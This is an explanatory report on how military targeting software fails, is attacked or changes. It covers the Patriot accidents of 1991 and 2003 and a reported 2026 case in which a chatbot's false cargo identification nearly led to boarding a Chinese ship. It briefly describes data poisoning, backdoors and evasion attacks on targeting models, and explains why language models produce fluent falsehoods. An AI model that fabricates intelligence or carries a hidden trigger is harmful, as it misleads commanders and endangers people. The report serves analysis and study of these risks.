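# Malfunction, hacking and self-improving targeting in military AI

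## How software-controlled weapons can fail, be attacked or change

Armed forces use software to detect, identify and attack targets. Some of it runs inside a weapon, such as a missile that homes in on a radar or a drone that searches for vehicles with a camera. Some runs in a headquarters, where it sorts intelligence and suggests targets to officers. An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks a target without a person carrying out those steps. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or assessments, which a person then approves or rejects. Either can lead to an attack on the wrong people or object if the software contains an error, an enemy interferes with it, or the model inside it has changed.

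Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on the operator's role in the attack, not on how sophisticated the software is. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American weapons of this kind, covers any weapon that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator can override it. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a United Nations expert group, applies nearly the same test. Fairly simple weapons can meet it. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches a wide area for radars and dives into the first one it finds, does so without modern AI.

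Disagreement over whether such weapons are already in use comes partly from different definitions of full autonomy. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that nobody has fielded full autonomy on board a drone, although automatic target recognition is routine in Ukraine. By full autonomy it means a drone that receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. In Scientific American's *Lethal AI Weapons Are on the Rise. What's Next?*, first published in 2024, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns against AI weapons, considers it well accepted that Ukraine has moved to fully autonomous weapons because jamming cuts the link to the pilot. These positions are closer than they sound, since a drone can select and attack a target by itself without coming close to meeting the CSIS definition.

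### One attack, step by step

A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. According to Scientific American, a typical one costs about $50,000, carries a few kilograms of explosive and has a range of up to 50 kilometres. Suppose an artillery unit launches one against tanks in farmland.

A camera under a drone records the ground and sends each image to the onboard computer as a grid of numbers. The computer feeds these numbers into a target recognition model, which assigns objects in the image to categories such as truck, tank or person. Its makers trained it on labelled pictures, adjusting its internal values until its answers mostly matched the labels. For a shape at the edge of a field, the model might return scores of 0.91 for tank, 0.07 for truck and 0.02 for everything else. The model can give a wrong answer a high score. In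 *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre (2016) describes an experiment in which image-recognition networks classified images that looked to people like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence.

The software then compares the score with a threshold, above which it treats the object as a target. The shape in the field counts as a tank at a threshold of 0.85 but not at 0.95. A lower threshold catches more real tanks but also produces more false positives, which are objects wrongly marked as targets, such as a combine harvester. If the score is high enough, the software checks its remaining rules, such as whether the object is inside the permitted area and there is still permitted time left. If every condition holds, it selects the object and starts the attack. For a loitering munition, weapon release means that the whole drone dives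 and explodes, while a larger drone would fire a missile and go on searching.

People set limits before this happens by choosing the categories, the threshold, the area and the time window, and by deciding whether to launch at all. The US Department of Defense requires weapons to complete their attacks within a timeframe and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or obtain further input from the operator. It classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks and the weapon homes in on it, and as autonomous if the operator names only a model of tank and the software finds the examples. The expert group used the same distinction in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

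In a decision-support system, a candidate target that passes the threshold appears on a screen, and nothing further happens until a person approves it. How much protection this gives depends on how carefully the person checks the target in the time available. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is called automation bias. An officer who has approved forty correct suggestions may barely look at the forty-first.

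The choice of sensor also affects the risk. Zak Kallenborn, a security analyst, told Scientific American that weapons that home in on strong radar signals rarely endanger civilians, because civilians don't carry high-powered radars. He considers weapons that rely on a camera alone much more prone to error. In 2007, Britain hurriedly redesigned its Brimstone missile for Afghanistan because it feared the missile would mistake a bus full of schoolchildren for a truck full of insurgents.

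### Malfunction, hostile action and a changed model

The US Department of Defense uses the word "failure" for everything from coding errors and operator mistakes to cyber-attacks, jamming and decoys. This usage suits a safety office, which has to prevent all of them, but it is too broad for an investigator because the causes call for different remedies.

A malfunction is a harmful failure that no adversary caused. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had not revealed how the software would react to the crossing. He also cites estimates that careful testing can reduce software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even at those rates 2,000 to 10,000 errors would remain, most of them presumably harmless.

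A trained model can malfunction even when there are no errors in its code. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in the model's training data and those in which it is used. For example, a model trained on summer photographs may fail to recognise a tank covered in snow, or may mistake a snow-covered barn for a tank.

Hostile action covers several methods, which work at different points in the attack sequence. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

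| Method | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Gains unauthorised access to a system's software, data or communications | An enemy gets into a maintenance laptop and enlarges the permitted attack area |
| Jamming | Drowns a radio or navigation signal in noise so that the receiver loses it | The operator's order to abort never reaches the drone |
| Spoofing | Sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real | False navigation signals put the drone's computed position five kilometres from its true one |
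| Data poisoning | Alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves | Someone labels pictures of ambulances as troop carriers |
| Backdoor | Plants a hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present | The model ignores any tank with a certain painted symbol |
| Evasion attack | Changes what a finished model sees so that it errs | A printed patch on a tank's roof pushes its score below the threshold |

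An enemy who has studied a weapon may be able to manipulate it without touching its software, by exploiting its predictable reactions. Scharre calls this "behavioral hacking." For example, an army that knows a munition dives at radars can switch on a cheap transmitter as bait. Hostile action also differs from malfunction in its timing, because an attacker can wait to exploit a weakness until doing so causes the most harm.

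Scharre thinks that cutting a weapon's radio link to keep hackers out is a poor trade-off, because malicious software can still enter during maintenance, for instance on a USB stick, and operators lose their means of stopping the weapon. Jamming can also cut the link, so designers must decide in advance whether a drone that loses contact will attack only targets that people have already approved or go on to attack whatever it finds.

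A change in the model can also cause a wrong attack, even without a bug or enemy interference. People call two different processes "self-improving". Retraining means updating a model on new data away from the battlefield, then installing the new version. A manufacturer might add last month's drone footage to its training data, retrain the model, test it and send it to the units. Learning in use means the model changes its own behaviour after deployment, without people testing and releasing a new version. For example, a drone might count each explosion it records as a success and adjust its own scores in flight, until by evening it attacks objects it passed over in the morning.

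The US Department of Defense expects weapons to be retrained, and wants testers to confirm that their algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Changes made after the initial operational tests require new tests to show that safety features have not degraded. If the weapon originally needed senior approval, a substantial enough change to its algorithms requires that approval again. These checks can miss problems. A new version could recognise tanks better but ambulances worse, for example, and still have a higher overall accuracy. But the checks at least give people a chance to examine a change, and they lose that chance when a weapon learns in use. Some governments reserve the word "autonomous" for weapons that do something like this. According to Scientific American, China's definition describes a weapon that can "learn autonomously" and expand its capabilities beyond human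 expectations. A drone that attacks without approval but uses a fixed model might therefore be autonomous under the American definition but not the Chinese one.

Jones (2021), in *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, claims that autonomous weapons are "unpredictable by design", programmed to behave erratically to stay ahead of enemy systems. Jones names no weapon that works this way. Scharre calls the general idea that autonomous weapons are inherently unpredictable a common misunderstanding, because a complex system may behave predictably in most conditions, though testers cannot check all of them. Scharre's account better describes a fixed model, which should give the same image the same score each time but has not been tested on every image it will encounter in battle.

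### Why identical copies matter

A common-mode failure occurs when one flaw makes every copy of a system fail in the same way. Drones running the same software version share its flaws, whereas rifles from the same factory wear out in different ways. Engineers also use the term more loosely for a single event that disables several safeguards together, as when the 2011 tsunami at Fukushima knocked out 12 of the nuclear plant's 13 backup generators.

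If 1,000 drones each have a 1% chance of attacking a wrong target on a given day, and they err independently, the expected number of failures that day is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results usually fall from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1. On nearly all days, between 4 and 16 drones fail, and more than 20 fail on fewer than one day in 500. The chance that all 1,000 fail on the same day is 0.01 to the power of 1,000, which is effectively zero.

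If 1,000 identical drones instead share a flaw that has a 1% chance of appearing on a given day and makes all of them fail when it does, the expected number of failures per day is again 10, but the standard deviation is about 99.5. On average, nothing goes wrong on 99 days in 100, and on the remaining day all 1,000 drones attack wrong targets. An army that can cope with ten mistakes a day may not be able to cope with a thousand in one day, especially if the drones hit its own troops or a neighbouring state.

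The shared flaw is also harder to find. In a one-day trial, the chance of seeing no failures is about 1 in 23,000 for the independent fleet and 99% for the identical fleet.

Real fleets fall between these two cases. Drones over a forest and drones over a city meet different conditions, so a flaw triggered by a particular sight will not affect them all at once. But even a correlation of 0.1 between any two drones' failures, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means always together, raises the standard deviation of the number of failures from 3.1 to about 32. An adversary can increase the correlation by supplying the trigger everywhere at once. Using many types of drone reduces it. CSIS counts around 400 types in Ukrainian service, which limits how many drones any one flaw can affect unless many types carry the same recognition model.

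The question becomes more pressing as the number of weapons grows. Jones points out that one person could activate a whole swarm, so the harm depends on the number of weapons and no longer on the number of soldiers. The American military is moving towards larger numbers. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* describes it as part of a shift from costly conventional weapons to cheaper, AI-driven ones. One advantage of copying the same software to every weapon is that a single corrected version can repair the entire fleet.

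### How much damage before someone can stop it

Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, focused his 2016 argument on what happens when an autonomous weapon fails. He assumed that the weapon works properly and lawfully most of the time, and he set aside legal and moral objections. His measure is "damage potential", the harm a failing system can do before a person corrects it. It depends on how destructive each attack is, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can reach and how long it takes before anyone can intervene.

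He compared weapons that could all use the same radar-seeking sensor, and supposed that the sensor mistook friendly radars for enemy ones. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, so it has little time to find a wrong one. A Harpy searches for more than two and a half hours and its crew may be unable to recall it, but it has only one warhead, so it can hit at most one wrong target. A hypothetical drone with several missiles might stay up for 8 to 24 hours. If a person approves each shot, they can halt the attacks after the first mistake. Without approval or supervision, the drone can keep attacking until it runs out of missiles.

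The number of wrong attacks is roughly the number of failing copies multiplied by either the ammunition each one carries or its attack rate times the delay before an operator stops it, whichever is smaller. Suppose a drone carries six missiles and attacks a wrong target every ten minutes. If an operator stops it after 20 minutes, it has made two wrong attacks. If nobody can reach it, it makes six. If fifty copies fail together, the totals are 100 and 300, assuming there are enough wrong targets within range.

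Even a weapon with a low failure rate can attack its own side many times in a major campaign. Scharre writes that a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an attack might look safe to a minister, but that a major campaign can involve millions of encounters with friendly forces. One million encounters at that rate would produce 100 attacks. He takes the figure of millions of encounters from an official review of the Patriot missile battery's record in 2003.

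People also make mistakes, often under the same time pressure, and Scharre largely accepts this point. At least 30 countries have defensive weapons that can fire without waiting for human approval, because a salvo of rockets could arrive faster than operators can respond. He notes that in chess games where a player has only 30 to 60 seconds to decide, a human partner adds nothing to the computer and may make its play worse. Human approval also did not prevent the Patriot accidents of 2003.

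On the other side, he quotes an account from the Kosovo war. In April 1999 an American crew was steering a bomb by its infrared camera towards what they believed was a radar. Twelve seconds before impact the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer turned the bomb into an empty field.

Scharre's main answer, though, is that people make different mistakes, and thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one at the same moment. This argument is persuasive for soldiers who judge for themselves. It is weaker for a thousand officers who approve suggestions from one model, because they will repeat the model's errors to the extent that they do not check its suggestions. An operator can limit the damage only if they have some information that does not come from the failing software, as the Kosovo crew had in their camera picture,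 and enough time to act on it.

There is little public evidence on whether people or machines make the first mistake more often. Militaries seldom release performance data. Scientific American reports that when a British parliamentary inquiry asked about AI weapons in September 2023, the deputy commander of UK Strategic Command said only that studies comparing autonomous and non-autonomous systems were under way.

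## The Patriot missile battery: a clock error in 1991 and friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

The Patriot is an American surface-to-air missile system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. The versions used in the wars of 1991 and 2003 followed fixed rules written by engineers and used no machine learning, so their accidents show how ordinary software can fail in a weapon. The accidents were malfunctions, since no enemy interfered with the batteries. In 1991 a battery failed to fire at a missile that killed 28 soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

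A Patriot battery has one radar, a control station and eight launchers. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a US General Accounting Office investigation for Congress, the designers expected it to face Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. They also expected it to run for only a few hours in one place before moving to avoid detection. In the Gulf War, the Army put batteries in permanent positions and used them against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that fly at about 3,750 miles per hour.

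### Dhahran, 25 February 1991

When the radar picks up an object that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be on the next scan. It then ignores everything outside the range gate, a small region around that point. If the object appears inside the gate, the system confirms it as a Scud and can fire. The prediction depends on the object's velocity and the time of the last detection, so an error in the time puts the gate in the wrong place.

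The clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. *The Patriot Missile Failure*, a university teaching page, explains that the program multiplied this count by 1/10 to get seconds. The fraction 1/10 has no exact form in binary, just as 1/3 has none in decimal. In binary, 1/10 is 0.000110011001100…, with digits that continue forever. The computer's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, had room for only 24 bits, so the program cut off the remaining digits.

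GAO's figures fit 0.1 being cut off after 23 binary places, presumably because the remaining bit held the sign. The stored value was then about 0.0999999046, so the clock lost about 0.0000000954 seconds with each tick. At ten ticks per second, it ticked 3,600,000 times in 100 hours and lost about 0.34 seconds. The teaching page puts the cut at 24 binary places, but that would give a drift of only 0.13 seconds, which doesn't match GAO's figure.

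At 3,750 miles per hour, a Scud covers about 1,676 metres per second, so it travels roughly 575 metres in 0.34 seconds. GAO puts the shift of the gate at 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, a fifth more than the 3,750 miles per hour it gives elsewhere in its report. By either figure, the radar was searching more than half a kilometre from the missile.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
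|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Officials at the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50% or more. Israeli recordings showed a 20% shift after 8 hours, which implies a limit of about 20 hours. Alpha Battery, which guarded the Dhahran air base in Saudi Arabia, had been running for over 100 hours on 25 February, so by this estimate it had been unable to track a Scud for more than three days. It did not fire at the Scud, which hit an Army barracks, killing 28 American soldiers and wounding 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

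The slow clock alone should not have caused the failure. If every time is wrong by the same proportion, the error almost disappears when the computer subtracts one time from another. Over one second, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves less than two millimetres. *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992) traces the problem to an incomplete software update. Programmers had introduced a more accurate way of converting the time, but had not inserted it in all of the half-dozen or so places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a rough time from an accurate one, and the errors no longer cancelled.

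### A fault the Army already knew about

American commanders had portable data recorders but chose not to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. On 11 February, two weeks before the Scud attack, the Army's Patriot Project Office received the Israeli recordings showing the 20% shift. It released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but didn't say how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

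GAO reports that Army officials attributed the delay in delivering the new software to the time needed to arrange air and ground transport in wartime. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so the crew could have managed without the new software if they had been told to restart every few hours. Army officials never used the Israeli data to work out how long a battery could safely run. They presumed that nobody would leave one on long enough for it to lose its targets.

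In *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, Ding (2024) blames the gap between the soldiers who used the Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software. That gap explains the outcome better than slow transport does, because a message giving a 20-hour limit on running time could have reached Dhahran well before the corrected software.

The clock error explains why the battery did not fire, but firing might not have saved the 28 soldiers, because the battery could have missed. Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. The Army claimed during the war that Patriots had intercepted 80% of Scuds in Saudi Arabia, but testimony in a later congressional investigation suggested that the true rate could be below 10%.

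### From semi-automatic to automatic fire

The Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with air defence systems as an Army psychologist. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would accept a high risk of error. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and a track is easier to misread, and early guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army later began using the Patriot against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to control each step. Hawley writes that the Army came out of the Gulf War "very full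 of itself" about the system and relied on automatic fire more than its record justified, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

The Patriot's task in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, but they had no general task of shooting down aircraft.

### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

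At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen indicating an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. They queried the track electronically, got no reply and fired. The missile struck the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed the pilot and navigator.

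*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) gives the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry. The Patriot computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to its query. Its criteria were very broad because they had to cover the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The Board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

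The query was part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). A battery sends a radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted form, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. Ground staff tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before its engines started, and it worked, but there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during its mission. The Board thought the most likely cause was a power failure that might not have shown up in the cockpit. The crew had no reason to follow the procedures for flying without IFF.

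The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The Board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power would presumably not have replied in either mode.

The Patriot crew also knew little about the airspace around them. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off, not that it fired by itself. The crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had known more about the surrounding air traffic.

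The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats and included little on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile that destroyed its radar but hurt nobody. Ding reports that pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, wrote in his last email home that avoiding Patriots was one of his top concerns. On 2 April a Patriot missile killed him near Karbala as he returned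 from a mission.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made the launchers ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. Ding adds that when several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce such "ghost tracks".

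The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare for an attack. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it became ready. Hawley thinks the interceptor, which carries its own seeker for the last part of its flight, found no ballistic missile and picked up White's jet instead. Scharre treats this as possible but unproven, because Army investigators could not establish why the missile hit the aircraft.

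US Central Command described the accident differently. Its investigation found that two batteries had misidentified the jet as an incoming Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The published summary did not explain the misidentification. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the summary appeared more than 20 months after White's death. In both accounts, the system reported a missile where there was none, but the accounts differ on whether the track came from the jet or from interference between radars.

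An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and attributed it to hindsight. White's father, a former combat pilot, told Ricks's newspaper that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

According to Scharre, the battery that hit the Tornado needed a person's approval to fire, and the battery's crew approved the shot. In the F/A-18 case, an officer started an automatic launch without realising it. Requiring a person to approve every shot might have saved White, but that requirement did not save the Tornado's crew.

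### Software, identification equipment or training

In *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for a Texas television station, Riggs (2004) asked whether chronic faults in the newly upgraded Patriot had contributed to White's death. The false track makes such faults a strong explanation for the downing of the F/A-18. In the Tornado case, the program seems to have correctly applied rules that were too broad. Operational tests had already shown that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but Ding notes that nobody had corrected the problem or included it in operator training. "Bad software" is therefore a fair description only if it covers the designers' requirements as well as errors in the code.

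Central Command put more weight on the identification equipment. It concluded that the failed transponder led the Patriot to misidentify the Tornado, and that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures and were not negligent (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British Board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shooting. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

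Bad equipment cannot explain both shootings, though. If the track on 2 April came from interference, there was no aircraft behind it to answer a query. Even in the Tornado case, someone had decided that the computer should treat a missing reply as a sign of hostility, although a broken transponder can just as well cause one. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

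The Defense Science Board also criticised how crews used the system. It was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software, which makes sense under a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days of war the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile.

With so few real targets, even an accurate system can raise more false alarms than true ones. A system that recognised every enemy missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile would have raised nine true alarms and about ten false ones over the campaign. A crew that believed every alarm would have been wrong about more than half of them.

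The actual record was better, with Patriots shooting down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But Scharre points out that these were also two of the system's 11 engagements, or 18%, a rate that Army investigators called unacceptable. Ding's figure of 25% is higher because it also counts the F-16, which no Patriot fired at.

Ding doubts that better crews would have made much difference, because with the identification equipment failing, even experienced operators would have had very little time or information to overrule the computer. He traces the accidents to the way the Army bought the software. Raytheon, the main contractor, won a contract to modernise it in 1985 and put off most testing with soldiers until the design was nearly finished, when changes were difficult and expensive.

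This helps explain why known faults survived into the war. It explains less about the failed transponder, which was on a British aircraft. Ding also concedes that the ghost tracks would have been hard to discover during development. He underrates the crew's part in the Tornado case, because the Board found that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, and waiting required no extra information. The Tornado was lost because several faults coincided, and correcting any one of at least three (the transponder, the classification criteria or the rush to fire) would probably have prevented it. The false track and the confusion about the firing mode explain the loss of the F/A-18 much better than the identification equipment does.

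### Automation bias in weapon crews

Scharre describes the Patriot crew's approval of the shot at the Tornado as automation bias, and an Army investigation criticised Patriot units for "trusting the system without question". The bias came partly from policy, since the Army had taught crews to trust the computer.

Hawley explains why crews would tend to over-trust such a system even without that instruction. A computer that is right for months gives its operators little reason to check it, and people are bad at staying alert when nothing happens. A general who asked for Hawley's help after the shootings described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who only monitor also lose practice at making decisions, so they are slow to take over when something goes wrong. Taking over was even harder on the Patriot because its automatic mode gave crews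 few chances to intervene.

Training could have offset some of this, but Hawley found it too short and too dependent on memorised drills. Crews practised these until they qualified for duty, but had little experience of cases in which the computer was wrong. He concluded that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever the rules require of its operators.

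More human involvement does not always help. In July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Ding writes that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. The display did not show how fast the altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings and work it out themselves during combat.

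Hawley would also keep automatic fire, since crews still need it against a mass missile attack. He wants crews to learn when the system is reliable and when they need to check it more closely. Learning this takes long practice on difficult cases.

### What changed after 2003

The first precaution, putting launchers on standby, failed within days. After White's death the Air Force barred Patriots from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again during the campaign. But Hawley thinks the rule effectively took the system out of action, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. He writes that it was luck that no more missiles came. The absence of further accidents is therefore weak evidence that the Patriot had become safer.

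The British reviewers recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every way the Tornado's transponder could fail. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that it was carrying out the inquiry's recommendations. The Defense Science Board called for repairing Mode 4, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft and improving links between air defence systems. It also called for giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

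The US Army added oversight to the decision to fire and began to include incidents like those of 2003 in its training. Instructors now encourage operators to question the computer's classification and show them how to check it. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had since corrected the problems behind the shootings. Hawley, who had worked on the Army's response, was much less confident a year later. Training had not become substantially longer, and crew members still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested software upgrades, particularly when a test departed from its script and put crews in situations they had not practised.

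## A chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to an intelligence report, the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Shortly before the operation, officials discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The error was in the intelligence that commanders use to decide whether there is anything to act against, an earlier stage than in the Patriot case, where the software failed while soldiers were deciding whether to fire.

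Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Later articles mostly retell theirs, so they add little independent evidence.

### From a cargo list to aircraft in the air

The episode began when US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, provided intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of goods on board. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and produced the false identification. The analyst used AI again to write this up in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the document then circulated across the military.

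This account rests entirely on unnamed sources. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* gives the clearest breakdown of CNN's sourcing. Four sources said the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. One source called the chatbot's report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

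The retellings also disagree about who caught the mistake. Townhall's *A False Intelligence Report Nearly Started a War With China* (2026) credits an analyst at Special Operations Command. In the fuller versions, that analyst had used the chatbot, and other officials found the error when they examined the report more closely. Townhall probably merged the analyst with those officials.

The Pentagon and the Hawaii command did not respond to CNN. An unnamed Defense Department official quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* declined to discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged operations, but said that the department was committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". The official neither confirmed nor denied the story. If CNN's account is right, a decision-support system malfunctioned, since nobody has suggested that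 an adversary caused the error.

The claim about a war is the weakest part. Nobody boarded the ship, and a boarding would not necessarily have led to fighting. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of taking chemical-weapon ingredients to Iran. China eventually agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia, inspectors found none, and the dispute ended with Chinese demands for an apology. An armed boarding during a war would have been much more dangerous than that inspection. The Yinhe case also shows that intelligence services could make this kind of mistake long before chatbots existed.

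### Why a chatbot can be fluent and wrong

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete.

Suppose a manifest lists vacuum pumps, which both ordinary factories and uranium enrichment plants use. After the words "These pumps are probably meant for", a model might give "uranium" a probability of 0.45 and "industrial" 0.35, with the rest spread over other words. If it picks "uranium", its next sentences have to fit that choice, so they tend to give reasons for it, sometimes with details that appear in no source.

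The analyst sees only the finished paragraph, with no score to compare with a threshold. Even the hidden 0.45 would not help much, because it measures how likely a word is to come next, not how likely the claim is to be true.

Fluency is also much easier to learn than facts. Grammar follows patterns that recur in billions of sentences, while a particular shipment may appear in one document or none. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech use birthdays as an example, because no pattern lets a model work out one person's birthday from other people's. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model that has had only this first stage of training to get at least about a fifth of them wrong.

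Their second argument is that tests reward guessing. Most of the influential tests they examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On 100 questions where a model has a 30% chance of guessing correctly, a model that always guesses scores about 30 points and makes about 70 false statements, while one that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements but scores zero. Developers who train and choose models by these scores will end up with the one that guesses.

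The researchers propose deducting points for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, a guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 9 = −6. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. More generally, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes a guess worthwhile only when its probability of being right is above t. This helps only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right and customers accept a product that declines to answer more often, which an analyst in a hurry may not.

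The chatbot was given documents to work from, which makes a model less dependent on what it absorbed in training. A model can still combine two true facts into a false one, for example by confusing a pump maker with a sanctioned company that has a similar name. It is not public whether the chatbot invented a detail about the ship or drew a bad conclusion from genuine documents. People call both errors "hallucination", but looking up the cited document would expose an invention, while catching a bad inference might take someone who knows about pumps.

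A better model might have avoided the mistake. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* points out that the newest models invent results less often than older, cheaper ones, though they still make errors. Outsiders don't know which chatbot the analyst used, so they can't say how much of the mistake was due to that product.

### How the mistake came to look like intelligence

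The second use of AI may have done more damage than the first. A colleague who reads a chatbot's answer on a screen knows where it came from, but the same claim in the official layout looks as if it is based on a satellite photograph or a trusted informant. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes the standard report as a document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable.

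Rewriting can also remove doubt, because a program can reword a claim without checking it. To take a hypothetical case, if the first answer was that the pumps "could be suitable for enrichment", a program asked to produce crisp official prose might turn this into "enrichment equipment". The mixture of sources makes a later check harder. A reader who knows that a report draws on secret intercepts may assume that an intercept supports its main conclusion, when the model supplied that conclusion itself.

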